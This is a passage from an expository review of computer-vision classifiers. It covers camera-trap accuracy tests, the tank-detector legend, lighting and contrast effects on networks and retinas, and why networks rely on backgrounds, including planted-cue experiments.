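Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, tested wildlife classifiers on 20,212 camera-trap images from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers share their pictures. One was DeepFaune v1.5.0, which covers European animals and was released in September 2026 by a French-led group. Another was Google's SpeciesNet, which has more than 2,000 labels and was trained on over 65 million images. Fergus also tested his own DeepFaune-UK v1.2, which he made by retraining an earlier DeepFaune classifier on 28 British classes.

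Under strict scoring, which required the exact species, DeepFaune got 56.5% right and SpeciesNet 59.0%. DeepFaune's score was limited by its labels as well as by any difficulty with the unfamiliar location. It has only one label for squirrels, so it can't output "grey squirrel", and it has no separate labels for rabbit, pheasant or woodpigeon. Fergus therefore scored the answers again, accepting any label that identified the animal as precisely as DeepFaune's list allows.

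| System | Exact species | DeepFaune's coarser groups | Empty frames given an animal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 56.5% | 91.4% | 11.3% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% | 7.4% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% | 29.7% |

Almost 35 points of DeepFaune's apparent failure came from its list of labels. Only the remaining 8.6% are errors of recognition or detection, a category that includes calling an empty frame an animal. (It also includes three muntjac, a small deer missing from DeepFaune's list.)

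SpeciesNet's 73.4% needs another correction, because the program returns a broader label, such as a family, when its confidence in a species is low. It labeled 2,264 images "deer family", 734 "animal", 653 "bird" and 506 "mammal". Even the coarser scoring counted all of these as wrong, because each label covers more than one of DeepFaune's groups. Together they make up 4,157 of its roughly 5,380 errors, or about three-quarters, and many of them may have been true. A broad label doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a deer is a roe deer, but it is a different failure from naming the wrong animal.

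Fergus's own model scored lower outside its training collection. Its F1 score, averaged over species, was 0.991 on crops held back from that collection and about 0.85 on the MammalWeb images, where F1 also reflected the detector's mistakes. The model labelled 407 roe deer as fallow deer, a species that doesn't appear in the test images. It also gave an animal label to 848 of the 2,857 empty frames. Most of those were boxes containing only background, but in a sample of 48, at least five contained an animal that the human labellers had missed. The model had separated red and grey squirrels almost perfectly at its training sites, but it labelled all three red squirrel pictures in the MammalWeb set as grey. Those pictures came from one burst, so they amount to a single mistake.

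Fergus reported that some MammalWeb pictures had accidentally ended up in his training archive, which weakens the test. He removed every burst that contained an exact copy, but the remaining pictures could still come from cameras the model had trained on. On 1,850 images from contributors with no known overlap, his model scored 90.5% under the coarser scoring, DeepFaune 89.9% and SpeciesNet 79.1%. Shared sites therefore don't seem to have inflated his model's result. Neither DeepFaune nor SpeciesNet has a matching score from its own training sites, so the British figures show how well they work in a new setting but not how much performance they lose by moving there.

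### A second test in Africa

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, a two-step system for 33 kinds of African animal, had not been trained on data from any of these countries, and it named 90.1% of the images correctly. Two detectors that find and name animals in a single step, trained on the same regional data as DeepFaune-SSA, scored 55.6% and 54.7%, and they found no animal in about a quarter of the images.

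The two-step system's advantage may come as much from varied training data as from splitting the job. MegaDetector was trained on millions of images from elsewhere, and the system's classifier started from DINOv3, a large vision transformer that had already learned general visual features. The one-step detectors had to learn both finding and naming from the regional pictures alone.

SpeciesNet scored 53.0%. It detected the animals but named a species in only 57% of the images, and mostly gave broader labels for the rest. If both figures refer to the same kind of answer, about nine in ten of its species names were correct, which is consistent with its British results.

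### The same camera, months later

A camera's background is only roughly constant. Grass grows, leaves fall, snow covers the ground, and the animals present change. Jeon and colleagues built their collection of 546 cameras to study these changes, choosing only those with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months.

The researchers first tested BioCLIP 2, a vision-language model trained on biological images that can name more than 800,000 species. They didn't train it on images from the sites, but they gave it images cropped around the animals and a list of the species expected at each camera. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. Each species counted equally in these scores, so a model couldn't do well just by naming the most common one. The researchers kept only images in which MegaDetector had detected an animal with high confidence.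 In ordinary use, missed animals would lower the scores.

It isn't clear why some cameras are easier for a classifier than others. Jeon and colleagues checked whether the model's confidence could identify the easy sites in advance. Confidence was moderately related to accuracy, but there were too many exceptions for a biologist to rely on it.

Retraining a classifier on labelled pictures from a difficult site can make it less accurate there. Jeon and colleagues divided the records of 20 cameras into periods of about a month. After each period, they retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy was 75.8% without retraining and 53.2% with it. Retraining lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, including one where it dropped from 66.0% to 11.4%.

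Change over time is part of the reason. To measure changes in the mix of species, the researchers added up how much each species' share of the images changed from one period to the next. If deer went from 80% of the images to 50% and foxes from 20% to 50%, the score would be 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. One camera they show averaged 0.77, so a model fitted to one month of its images would often be applied to a very different mix of species the next month. The scenery also changed, which this score doesn't measure.

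But time can't be the only reason. When Jeon and colleagues trained on images from all periods at once, which removes most of the difference between past and future, the retrained model still did worse than the original at 214 of the 546 cameras. They attribute this to the imbalance between species. The two most common species at a camera had about 4,500 images on average and the two rarest had about 49, so ordinary retraining favors the common animals and can make the model worse than before at recognizing the rare ones.

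A method that changes fewer weights and corrects for the imbalance raised the average at the 20 cameras to 82.2%, though five of them still ended up below their starting point. The same method reached 90.4% when it could train on every period, including the ones it would be tested on, so training without pictures from future periods seems to lower the average by about 8 points. Jeon and colleagues also tried two simple ways to predict, before labelling a new batch of pictures, whether retraining on it would help. Both did about as well as random guessing.

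## How do changes of brightness affect networks and eyes?

Lighting changed between camera sites, along with the scenery. In a common version of an often told story about lighting, the US Army wants a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. The network perfectly sorts unseen photographs from the original batch, but when the Pentagon tries it on a new batch, it does no better than chance. Someone then notices that the photographer took every tank picture on a cloudy day and every picture of empty forest on a sunny day, so the network has learned only to recognise the weather.

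The tank story is probably not true. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions dating back to 1992, calls it "definitely not real as usually told". The details vary: the tanks are in sunshine or under clouds, and they are American, Soviet or made of plywood. In a version that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, told in 2011, the photographs differed because two rolls of film had been developed differently, not because of the weather. No version has been traced to a report of the experiment.

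The story of a tank-detecting network that had only learned brightness probably began with a question from an audience member, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In an email reproduced in a discussion titled *machine learning and unintended consequences*, he recalled hearing a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier on a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and suggested that it had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He doesn't mention whether anyone checked this.

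*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* links the talk to a real project from 1962–63, in which Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. An early project report discusses the Laplacian, which compares each point with its neighbours and so discards overall brightness. If this is the work Fredkin heard about, its designers already knew of the problem he raised.

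The essay also argues that a modern convolutional network is unlikely to classify by total brightness. Its filters respond most to edges, developers often brighten and darken the training pictures at random, and most small projects start from a network already trained to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which is impossible by brightness alone. These arguments are sensible but aren't experimental evidence. The essay also mentions standardising the pixel values, but this helps less than it seems to, because many programs subtract one fixed average for the whole collection, which leaves a dark picture dark.

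Researchers can test for this kind of shortcut. *ICONIC-444* (2026) describes a collection of 3.1 million pictures, including some of almonds. To find out whether light or shadows revealed the classes, the researchers removed the almonds from the pictures and trained a ResNet-18 on the backgrounds. It did poorly on every version of the test set, so the backgrounds contained no useful information about the classes. The same test on the tank photographs could have answered Fredkin's question.

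### One filter in three kinds of light

Even if a network doesn't classify by total brightness, a change of light can alter what its filters detect. Take a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1, which is a one-dimensional Laplacian with its sign reversed. It covers three pixels in a row. Suppose that the filter has a threshold of 30, which the network subtracts from the weighted sum, and that the network replaces any negative result with 0. An object one pixel wide, such as a thin branch, has a luminance of 120 and the background behind it has 100. The sum is

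(−1 × 100) + (2 × 120) + (−1 × 100) = 40

and the output is 10, so the filter has detected the branch.

If the light halves, the three pixels become 50, 60 and 50. The sum drops to 20, which is below the threshold, so the filter outputs 0 and misses the branch, even though the contrast between branch and background hasn't changed.

Now suppose the light on the branch stays the same and only the background brightens, to 140. The sum is −40 and the output is again 0. This time the edge has changed sign, because the branch is now darker than the background.

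| Scene | Three pixels | Contrast | Sum | Output | Sum divided by local average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 120, 100 | 0.18 | 40 | 10 | 0.375 |
| Half the light | 50, 60, 50 | 0.18 | 20 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Brighter background | 140, 120, 140 | −0.15 | −40 | 0 | −0.300 |

The last column shows a possible remedy, dividing the sum by the average of the three pixels. The threshold has to shrink too, from 30 to about 0.28. The branch then passes it in both full and half light, with the same output of about 0.095. But dividing by the average can't make a negative sum positive, so the filter still misses the branch against the brighter background.

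A second filter with the opposite weights, 1, −2, 1, would detect it, because its sum divided by the average is 0.30, just above the threshold. The network's later layers would have to treat a response from either filter as evidence of a branch. They can learn this only from training pictures that show branches both lighter and darker than their surroundings. A network trained mostly on dark birds against bright sky might therefore be less accurate on the same birds against a dark hedge, even if its training pictures had included hedges.

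Software that brightens a picture often adds the same amount to every pixel, which is different from turning up the light. Adding 20 to each of the three original pixels leaves the sum at 40, because the weights −1, 2 and −1 add up to zero. The weights of a trained filter often don't. With weights of −1, 3 and −1, the same change would raise the sum by 20. Pixels also have a maximum value, usually 255. If a branch at 250 and a background at 230 both gain 30, both end up at 255 and the edge between them disappears.

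*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) reports a test of brightness changes on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. A small convolutional network that didn't standardise its inputs correctly named 91% of the unaltered test pictures. Brightening or darkening the pictures affected each type of clothing differently. Trousers were easier to recognise in brighter pictures, which the researchers attributed to the gap between the legs.

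*Image-Based Method For Measuring And Classification Of Iron Ore Pellets* (2025) describes a network-based industrial system that sometimes found nothing at all after the researchers severely changed the brightness of the pictures. They then varied the brightness of the training pictures and adjusted each new picture to match the brightness of the training collection. In both of these studies, the object's brightness changed along with the background's, so neither isolates the background's effect.

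### People and networks at low contrast

Researchers have compared networks with people most carefully on contrast. In these experiments, a program shrinks all the differences in brightness within a picture, much as fog does. At 10% contrast, the difference of 20 between branch and background becomes 2, and the filter's sum falls from 40 to 4. To correct for this, the network would have to divide by the typical difference between nearby pixels rather than by the local average, which hardly changes.

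Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed photographs at eight levels of contrast to five people. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, followed immediately by a pattern of noise, and the viewer then chose one of 16 categories. This procedure was meant to limit feedback in the brain, because the three networks being compared with people had no feedback.

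At full contrast, people and two of the networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, got about 91% to 94% of the pictures right, while the older AlexNet got 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, but VGG-16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG-16 got 17.5% right, while people and the other two networks were at about chance (6.25%). As the pictures faded, the networks' answers also bunched into a few categories, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly across all 16.

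Changes in contrast affected these networks much less than noise did. In another experiment in the same study, a small amount of random noise cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89.9% to 44.0%, but people's accuracy only from 80.5% to 75.1%.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the comparison to twelve kinds of change and to a newer network, ResNet-152. People were again slightly better at low contrast, and they had a larger lead on noisy, blurred and rotated pictures. Networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. For example, a network trained on pictures with scattered black and white pixels did no better than chance on pictures with uniform noise.

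Later models have mostly caught up with people. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including a low-contrast set. The best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, and a large vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures beat people on average. The number of training pictures mattered more than the design of the network.

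In the same study, three networks trained with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels, did unusually well on low-contrast pictures. SimCLR randomly crops, blurs and recolours its training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ordinary networks with labels on pictures altered in the same way, those networks did just as well, so the gain came from the alterations rather than from the lack of labels.

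People might have scored higher with more time, since each picture was again on screen for only a fifth of a second. Even so, image classifiers no longer generally perform poorly at low contrast. These experiments provide little evidence about backgrounds, though, because they faded the object and its surroundings together.

### Does the brightness of the background matter on its own?

A study of July 2026 comes closer to this question, because it left the object alone and changed what was behind it. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, tested a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2, a model that generates pictures from text. Such a model learns to remove noise from a picture with the help of a written description. To use it as a classifier, a program adds known noise to a photograph and asks the model to predict that noise once for each possible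 label. For a label *c*, the score is the average of

|*ε* − *ε̂*(*z*, *t*, *c*)|²

where *ε* is the noise that the program added, *ε̂* is the model's prediction, *z* is the noisy picture in compressed form, and *t* is the noise level. The label with the smallest error is the answer. A description that fits the picture should help the model to predict the noise, so the correct label should usually have the smallest error.

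This method has a weakness with backgrounds because it adds up the error over the whole picture, so a large background can add more to the total than a small object. Fathi and colleagues used 525 pictures from 20 classes to compare the classifier with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that reads the labels with the same text network.

| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
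| Original | 91.43% | 97.52% |
| Altered to conflict in colour | 76.76% | 92.00% |
| Altered to conflict in texture | 72.38% | 90.10% |
| Removed | 81.30% | 97.14% |

The altered backgrounds lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 14.7 and 19.1 percentage points. Fathi and colleagues put OpenCLIP's loss at about 2 points, but the accuracies they report give losses of 5.5 and 7.4. OpenCLIP still lost less accuracy than the diffusion classifier, though the difference is smaller than their summary implies. But OpenCLIP started with far fewer errors, and it was the more sensitive of the two when measured by the relative increase in error rate. Conflicting colours multiplied its error rate by about 3.2, from 2.5% to 8.0%, compared with about 2.7 for the diffusion classifier.

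The pictures without a background give clearer evidence that the diffusion classifier depends on the background. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the background was removed, while OpenCLIP's fell by only 0.4. A later model, Stable Diffusion 3, also lost about 15 points when the texture conflicted, but it named only 42.1% of the original pictures correctly.

None of these conditions isolates brightness. A background in a conflicting colour may be lighter or darker than the original, but it also has a different hue and may no longer look like a place where the object is usually found. The texture condition, which caused the larger loss, adds patterns that could hide the object's outline.

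Evidence from plain backgrounds suggests that brightness has a small effect on classifiers. The average accuracy of the 35 models that Bersch and colleagues tested varied little between black, white and noise backgrounds, even though black and white are as far apart in luminance as a picture allows. If background brightness were enough to defeat a classifier, these averages would probably differ more. They could still hide opposite effects, because a white background may help with a black cat and hurt with a white one. In the almond pictures, a uniform blue background also made little difference to a network trained on the originals, but the original backgrounds had no scenery that could have helped the network.

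The claim that background brightness alone makes classifiers fail therefore has little support so far. The filter example shows how it could happen, but a network has many filters, and some will respond to the reversed edge. A proper test would raise and lower only the scenery's luminance and count the errors separately for dark and pale objects. Neither Fathi and colleagues nor Bersch and colleagues ran such a test.

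### How eyes adjust to the light

Eyes must handle much larger changes in brightness than these tests used. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms* that the light reaching the retina can change by several orders of magnitude. It changes within a fraction of a second when the eye moves, within minutes when an animal walks into shade, and over hours as the sun rises. A nerve cell can produce only a limited range of responses. If that range had to cover both moonlight and noon, the small differences in brightness within any one scene would barely change the cell's response.

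Much of the eye's adjustment to brightness happens in the photoreceptors, the cells that turn light into electrical signals. In the dark, a molecule called cGMP holds open channels in the cell's membrane, and current flows in. Light starts a chain of reactions that breaks down cGMP, so channels close and the current falls. In steady bright light, the cell breaks down and replaces cGMP faster, so a further increase in light has a smaller and briefer effect. Calcium also enters through the channels. When they close, the calcium level falls, which speeds up cGMP production and helps the cell recover.

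The photoreceptor's response therefore depends on how much the light has changed relative to its recent level. A rise from 100 to 120 produces a similar response to a rise from 50 to 60. This is roughly the division in the filter example, except that the example used neighbouring pixels instead of the light that reached the same cell a moment earlier.

The reversed edge needs a different solution. A nerve cell can't fire fewer than zero times, just as the filter's output can't go below 0. The retina therefore has separate pathways, with ON cells that respond when a spot gets lighter and OFF cells that respond when it gets darker. A branch in front of a bright sky excites OFF cells, and a pale branch in front of a dark wood excites ON cells. A trained network can also contain filters of both kinds, so eyes have no advantage here in principle.

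Photoreceptor adaptation can be too slow when an animal turns quickly from a dark bush to a bright sky. The fruit fly has a further correction just behind its photoreceptors. Its L3 cells signal luminance itself, while many other cells mainly signal contrast. Dm12 cells pool luminance signals from a wider part of the view. The circuit uses these signals to correct the contrast response for background luminance, so that the same contrast produces a similar response against dark and bright scenery. This correction is closer than photoreceptor adaptation to dividing by a local average across space.

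### Adding photoreceptors to a network

Idrees and colleagues tested whether a network would benefit from adapting to light as photoreceptors do. They showed flickering checkerboards to pieces of primate retina at three light levels, the brightest 100 times the dimmest, and recorded from ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. They then trained two convolutional networks to predict when 37 of the cells would fire. One was conventional, and the other began with a layer of equations that describe how a photoreceptor turns light into current, including how it adapts.

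The researchers trained both networks on the bright and middle levels, then scored them by the percentage of the predictable variation in firing they explained. The conventional network's median score was 84% at the bright level and 78% at the middle one, but only 24% at the dim level, which was not used in training. The network with the photoreceptor layer scored 54% at the dim level.

The conventional network already adjusted each pixel by that pixel's average brightness over the film clip. It failed because it couldn't predict the timing of retinal cells' responses, which are slower in dim light. The photoreceptor layer slows down in dim light as the real cells do. The layer made no clear difference when the unseen brightness level fell between the two levels used in training.

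The photoreceptor layer also helped with films that imitated the view of a moving eye, where the brightness at each point changes rapidly. The median score for 57 cells rose from 68% with the conventional network to 81% with the layer. A simpler layer without adaptation reached 73%, which was not reliably better than the conventional network. The network with photoreceptors had about 538,000 adjustable numbers and the conventional one about 874,000, so extra size can't explain the gain.

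In a harder test with rat retinas, the researchers trained both networks on light 10,000 times brighter than the test light. The conventional network scored −52%, worse than always predicting the cell's average rate, while the network with photoreceptors scored 54%. The comparison favours the second network because the researchers had fitted its photoreceptor settings to dim-light recordings from another rat retina. The result shows that most of the change between day and night can come from the photoreceptors, but the test didn't use a completely unfamiliar light level.

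These networks predict the firing of cells in the retina and don't name objects. Much of the improvement at the dim level is in predicting when a cell responds, which doesn't matter for a classifier given a single still photograph. It might matter more for a system that tracks objects in video as the light changes, but Idrees and colleagues didn't test one.

### Judging a surface in changing light

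Besides adjusting to the light, an animal needs to know what the surfaces around it are like. Reflectance is the share of light that a surface reflects. The luminance that reaches the eye is the reflectance multiplied by the light falling on the surface, so a pale stone in shadow can send the eye the same amount of light as a dark stone in the sun. Lightness constancy is the ability to judge reflectance correctly despite such differences in lighting.

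Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, compared people and a convolutional network on this task. Each computer-generated scene contained two cubes with a small patch on top. One cube stood in the shadow of a large sphere, and the other stood in the light of a lamp outside the picture. People turned a mouse wheel to change the patch on the lit cube until it seemed to have the same surface as the patch in the shade. The researchers varied the strength of the lamp and measured constancy with the Thouless ratio:

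*τ* = (log *r*ₘ − log *r*₀) / (log *r*₁ − log *r*₀)

Here *r*₁ is the true reflectance of the shaded patch, *r*ₘ is the reflectance the viewer chose, and *r*₀ is the reflectance a viewer would choose by matching luminance alone. Suppose the shaded patch reflects 0.4 of the light and the other cube receives four times as much light. A viewer who matched only luminance would choose 0.1, giving a ratio of 0, and one who judged reflectance perfectly would choose 0.4, giving a ratio of 1. A choice of 0.2 is halfway between these on a logarithmic scale, so it would give a ratio of 0.5.

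People averaged 0.32 in the ordinary scenes (a later passage of the same study gives 0.38), and the network averaged 0.79. These scores don't show that networks handle changing light better than people in general, because the network had trained on more than 120,000 scenes of the same artificial kind, with the correct reflectance given for every pixel. The people had no such practice and saw simple matt shapes on a flat screen, where constancy is often weak. The human average also comes from only seven people, after the researchers excluded one who may have misunderstood the task and one of their own team who did unusually well.

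People and the network seem to have used different clues. In one set of scenes, the researchers adjusted the top of the lit cube so that the average luminance around both patches was the same. This made the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings useless for judging the surface. People's ratio fell to 0.09, so they were doing little more than matching luminance, while the network's ratio hardly changed. When the researchers removed the shadows from the floor, the network did much worse, while people did about as well as before. Several people said afterwards that they hadn't noticed that shadows were sometimes missing.

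People therefore depended heavily on the brightness of the immediate background, and changing it could mislead them about the surface in front. This differs from misidentifying an object, since a person can misjudge how pale a cow is and still see a cow. The network had learned to use shadows across the whole scene to work out where the light fell, which is closer to the best strategy for these pictures than what people did. But its strategy was fragile, because removing a single object's shadow could disrupt its estimates.

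Flachot and colleagues had avoided ray tracing, the most common way to make realistic computer images, because it tends to leave more grain in shadows than in bright areas. In a follow-up experiment, they showed that a network could learn to use this grain to judge how much light fell on a surface, while the grain did not affect people's judgments. Fredkin had only suspected that a network was using a by-product of the lighting, but this experiment showed a network doing so.

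## Why do networks learn the background at all?

A network can learn to use the grain in a shadow only if the grain helps predict the right answer in its training pictures. Scenery helps in the same way, because cows live in fields and people photograph them there. In their paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues call such a regularity a shortcut opportunity. One of their examples is a network that labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They argue that larger training sets don't remove these opportunities. If most cows stand on grass, a training set ten times the size will have about ten times as many cows on grass.

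The training objective lets the network use this regularity because evidence from any part of the picture can lower the penalty, −log *p*. Suppose half the pictures show cows and half show camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A network that always gives each animal a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69. If it uses only the background and gives a probability of 0.95 to the animal usually found there, the average drops to 0.20.

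About three-quarters of the remaining penalty comes from the 5% of pictures with an unusual background. Those pictures still push the network to learn what the animals look like, but learning this can now reduce the penalty much less than it could have at the start. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this penalty encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

### Cows, camels and the best rule for the training data

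Now suppose the network can also read the animal's shape, and that this reading is right 90% of the time, whatever the background. The best way to combine two independent clues is to add their log-odds. The log-odds of a clue are the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong:

background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

If an animal looks like a cow but stands on sand, its shape contributes log-odds of 2.20 for "cow" and the sand contributes 2.94 for "camel". The chance that it is a cow is only about 32%, so "camel" is the better guess. The best rule for the training data therefore follows the background whenever the two clues conflict. This rule scores 95% on similar pictures and 0% when every background is swapped. A rule that followed shape would score 90% on both, so it would look worse on an ordinary test set.

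If the shape reading improves to 97% accuracy, its log-odds rise to 3.48 and shape decides every conflict with the background. The network then scores 97% with either kind of background. This may be part of the reason more accurate networks tended to have smaller background gaps on ImageNet-9. Their gaps could shrink as they got better at recognizing the object, even if they learned just as much about scenery.

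Real networks don't switch from 0% to 97% like this, because some pictures show the object more clearly than others. Suppose a network can read shape correctly 99.9% of the time in the clear half of the pictures and 90% of the time in the blurred half. The best rule is to use shape in the clear pictures and background in the blurred ones, which scores about 50% when every background is swapped. If only a tenth of the pictures are blurred, it scores about 90%. As networks gradually got better at reading shape, swapping backgrounds would then reduce their accuracy by less and less, which is closer to what the composite tests found.

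The calculation doesn't explain why the shape reading was right only 90% of the time. A network that already uses the background has less to gain from improving its shape reading, so the 90% may be partly a result of the shortcut. The calculation also implies that a network should ignore the background if shape is always right, but networks often use the background even then.

### When shape is always right

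One explanation is that training favours features that are easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". They cite evidence that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, tends towards simple functions. A patch of green is probably simpler to detect than the outline of a cow in any pose. But this explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a feature is easy to learn is that the network learned it.

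Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked whether networks would still use the background without this advantage. They studied tasks in which a simple rule can always get the right answer from shape, while the background predicts it only most of the time. They proved that linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, can still learn to use the background, for two reasons.

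One reason is that the unusual pictures are few. Give each picture a shape reading *s*, which is always positive for cows and negative for camels, and a background value *b*, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes

score = *w* × *s* + *v* × *b*

and answers "cow" if the score is positive. With enough time, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the rule with the smallest weights that still gives every training cow a score of at least 1 and every training camel a score of −1 or less.

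Suppose a few of the many cows on grass are hard to recognize, with a shape reading of only 0.2, while the few cows on sand all happen to be easy, with a reading of 1. Camels have the same values with the signs reversed. A classifier that uses shape alone needs *w* = 5 to give the hard cows a score of 1, but the smallest weights that work are *w* = 1.67 for shape and *v* = 0.67 for background.

| Picture | Shape reading | Background | Score using shape alone | Score with the smallest weights |
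|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cow on grass (training) | 0.2 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy cow on sand (training) | 1 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard cow on sand (test) | 0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.33 |

Both classifiers get every training picture right, but the one with the smallest weights labels the hard cow on sand a camel. The background makes up for weak shape evidence in the common pictures, and moderate shape evidence is enough to overrule it in the rare ones. Nagarajan and colleagues call this imbalance a geometric skew. To measure it, take the size of the shape weights needed for the unusual pictures alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If this ratio is *r*, then the background weight satisfies

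1 − 2√*r* ≤ *v* ≤ 1/*r* − 1

In the cow example, *r* is 1/5, so *v* must lie between 0.11 and 4. As the unusual pictures disappear, *r* approaches 0 and *v* must be at least about 1. When each animal appears equally often on both backgrounds, *r* is close to 1 and *v* must be close to 0.

The argument holds only if the required weights grow as a collection gets larger. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult pictures, but they don't prove it.

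The other reason is that training stops before it has corrected an early reliance on the background. Suppose every cow has the same shape reading, so there are no hard cases and the smallest weights ignore the background. At the start of training, all pictures have about the same influence. With 95% of backgrounds typical, the first step raises the background weight in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and the shape weight in proportion to 1. Later steps favour shape, but by then most penalties are small, and so are the adjustments. The background's share of the score shrinks roughly as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time, so the share at 1,000 steps is not halved until step 1,000,000.

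To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of every training picture and added an artificial cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. For a second training set, they repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. This added no new pictures, hard or easy, but networks trained on the second set relied more on the cue.

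In another test, the researchers tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no link between the tint and the animal. When every test picture was green, a ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20%. The researchers trace this to a hidden correlation between the label and the difference between two colour channels. A change in colour can therefore cause errors even if nobody could have guessed the animal from the tint during training.

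The proofs cover only linear classifiers, and the artificial cues were lines and tints instead of scenery. Nagarajan and colleagues expect more complicated networks to fail in other ways too. Their results still show that a classifier can use the background even when it reads shape reliably.

### Planting a cue

Researchers can't easily measure how well grass predicts cows in a large collection of pictures, but they can add a cue of known reliability. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) changed a single pixel in each training picture from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Each enlarged picture had 50,176 pixels. The changed pixel's colour and approximate position depended on the picture's class.

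Two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, scored almost 100% on new pictures that contained the pixel for their class. With a pixel from another class, accuracy dropped to chance or below, so the networks were often naming the pixel's class instead of the object's. With no added pixel, VGG-16 scored near chance and ResNet-101 somewhat better. Standard methods for preventing networks from memorising their training pictures didn't help.

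Training a network on unaltered pictures first didn't stop it from relying on the pixel either. Malhotra and colleagues trained VGG-16 on such pictures until it scored almost 90%, then continued training with the pixel added. Afterwards its accuracy was 0% with the wrong pixel and close to chance without one, so it had lost what it had learned about the objects. In a separate experiment, they added the pixel to only three of the ten classes. The network learned to recognise the other seven from the pictures themselves, but still depended on the pixel for those three.

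So far, this fits the cow and camel calculation. The network could classify the objects with about 90% accuracy, but the pixel almost always indicated the right class, so the best rule for the training data was to follow the pixel. But the researchers also trained a network with the pixel in only 90% of the pictures. The best rule was then to use the pixel when it was there and the object when it wasn't, which should still give about 90% accuracy on pictures without the pixel. The network scored only about 70% on those pictures. A common cue can therefore reduce how much a network learns about the object, even when the network needs the object to classify some of the training pictures.

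### Do people learn a planted cue?

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, had people and a ResNet-50 learn to sort unfamiliar figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches arranged in five segments. Both the overall shape and a second cue predicted the category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the location and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure. Test figures with only one cue, or with two that disagreed, showed which cue a learner had used. Each experiment had 25 human participants.

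People ignored the first three cues. When the figures had no coherent shape and only one of these cues remained, people got 20% to 24% right, compared with 20% for guessing. This hardly changed when the researchers removed the shape from a fifth of the training figures, which made the other cue more reliable than shape. The network relied more on the second cue than on shape even when both were perfectly reliable, and almost entirely on the second cue when shape became less reliable.

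The network had trained on ImageNet before the experiment, so the researchers also tried a version trained on pictures designed to make it rely on shape. This version used shape more when both cues were equally reliable. But it switched to the second cue when that became more reliable, even when the researchers trained only the last of its 50 layers.

People may have ignored the small cues because they couldn't use them, not because they trusted shape more. When Malhotra and colleagues removed the shape, people still scored at chance with the single patch or segment. Telling them what to look for, showing each figure for three seconds instead of one and offering a larger bonus didn't help. The researchers suggest that limited working memory is one reason, since a person must compare several colours with those of earlier figures.

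The result was different when the cue was the colour of the whole figure. When colour and shape were equally reliable, 13 of the 25 people relied mainly on colour and 12 on shape. When colour became more reliable, 18 relied on it. A field or a beach is large and easy to see, so it is more like the colour of a whole figure than a single patch. The experiments therefore show that people overlook small, complicated cues, but not that they would overlook a background that reliably predicted the answer.

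### Is the problem a bias towards texture?

Texture means fine, repeated detail, such as fur or blades of grass. If networks rely on texture more than on outline, that could help explain why they use backgrounds, because grass and sand are textures that can fill more of a picture than the animal does.

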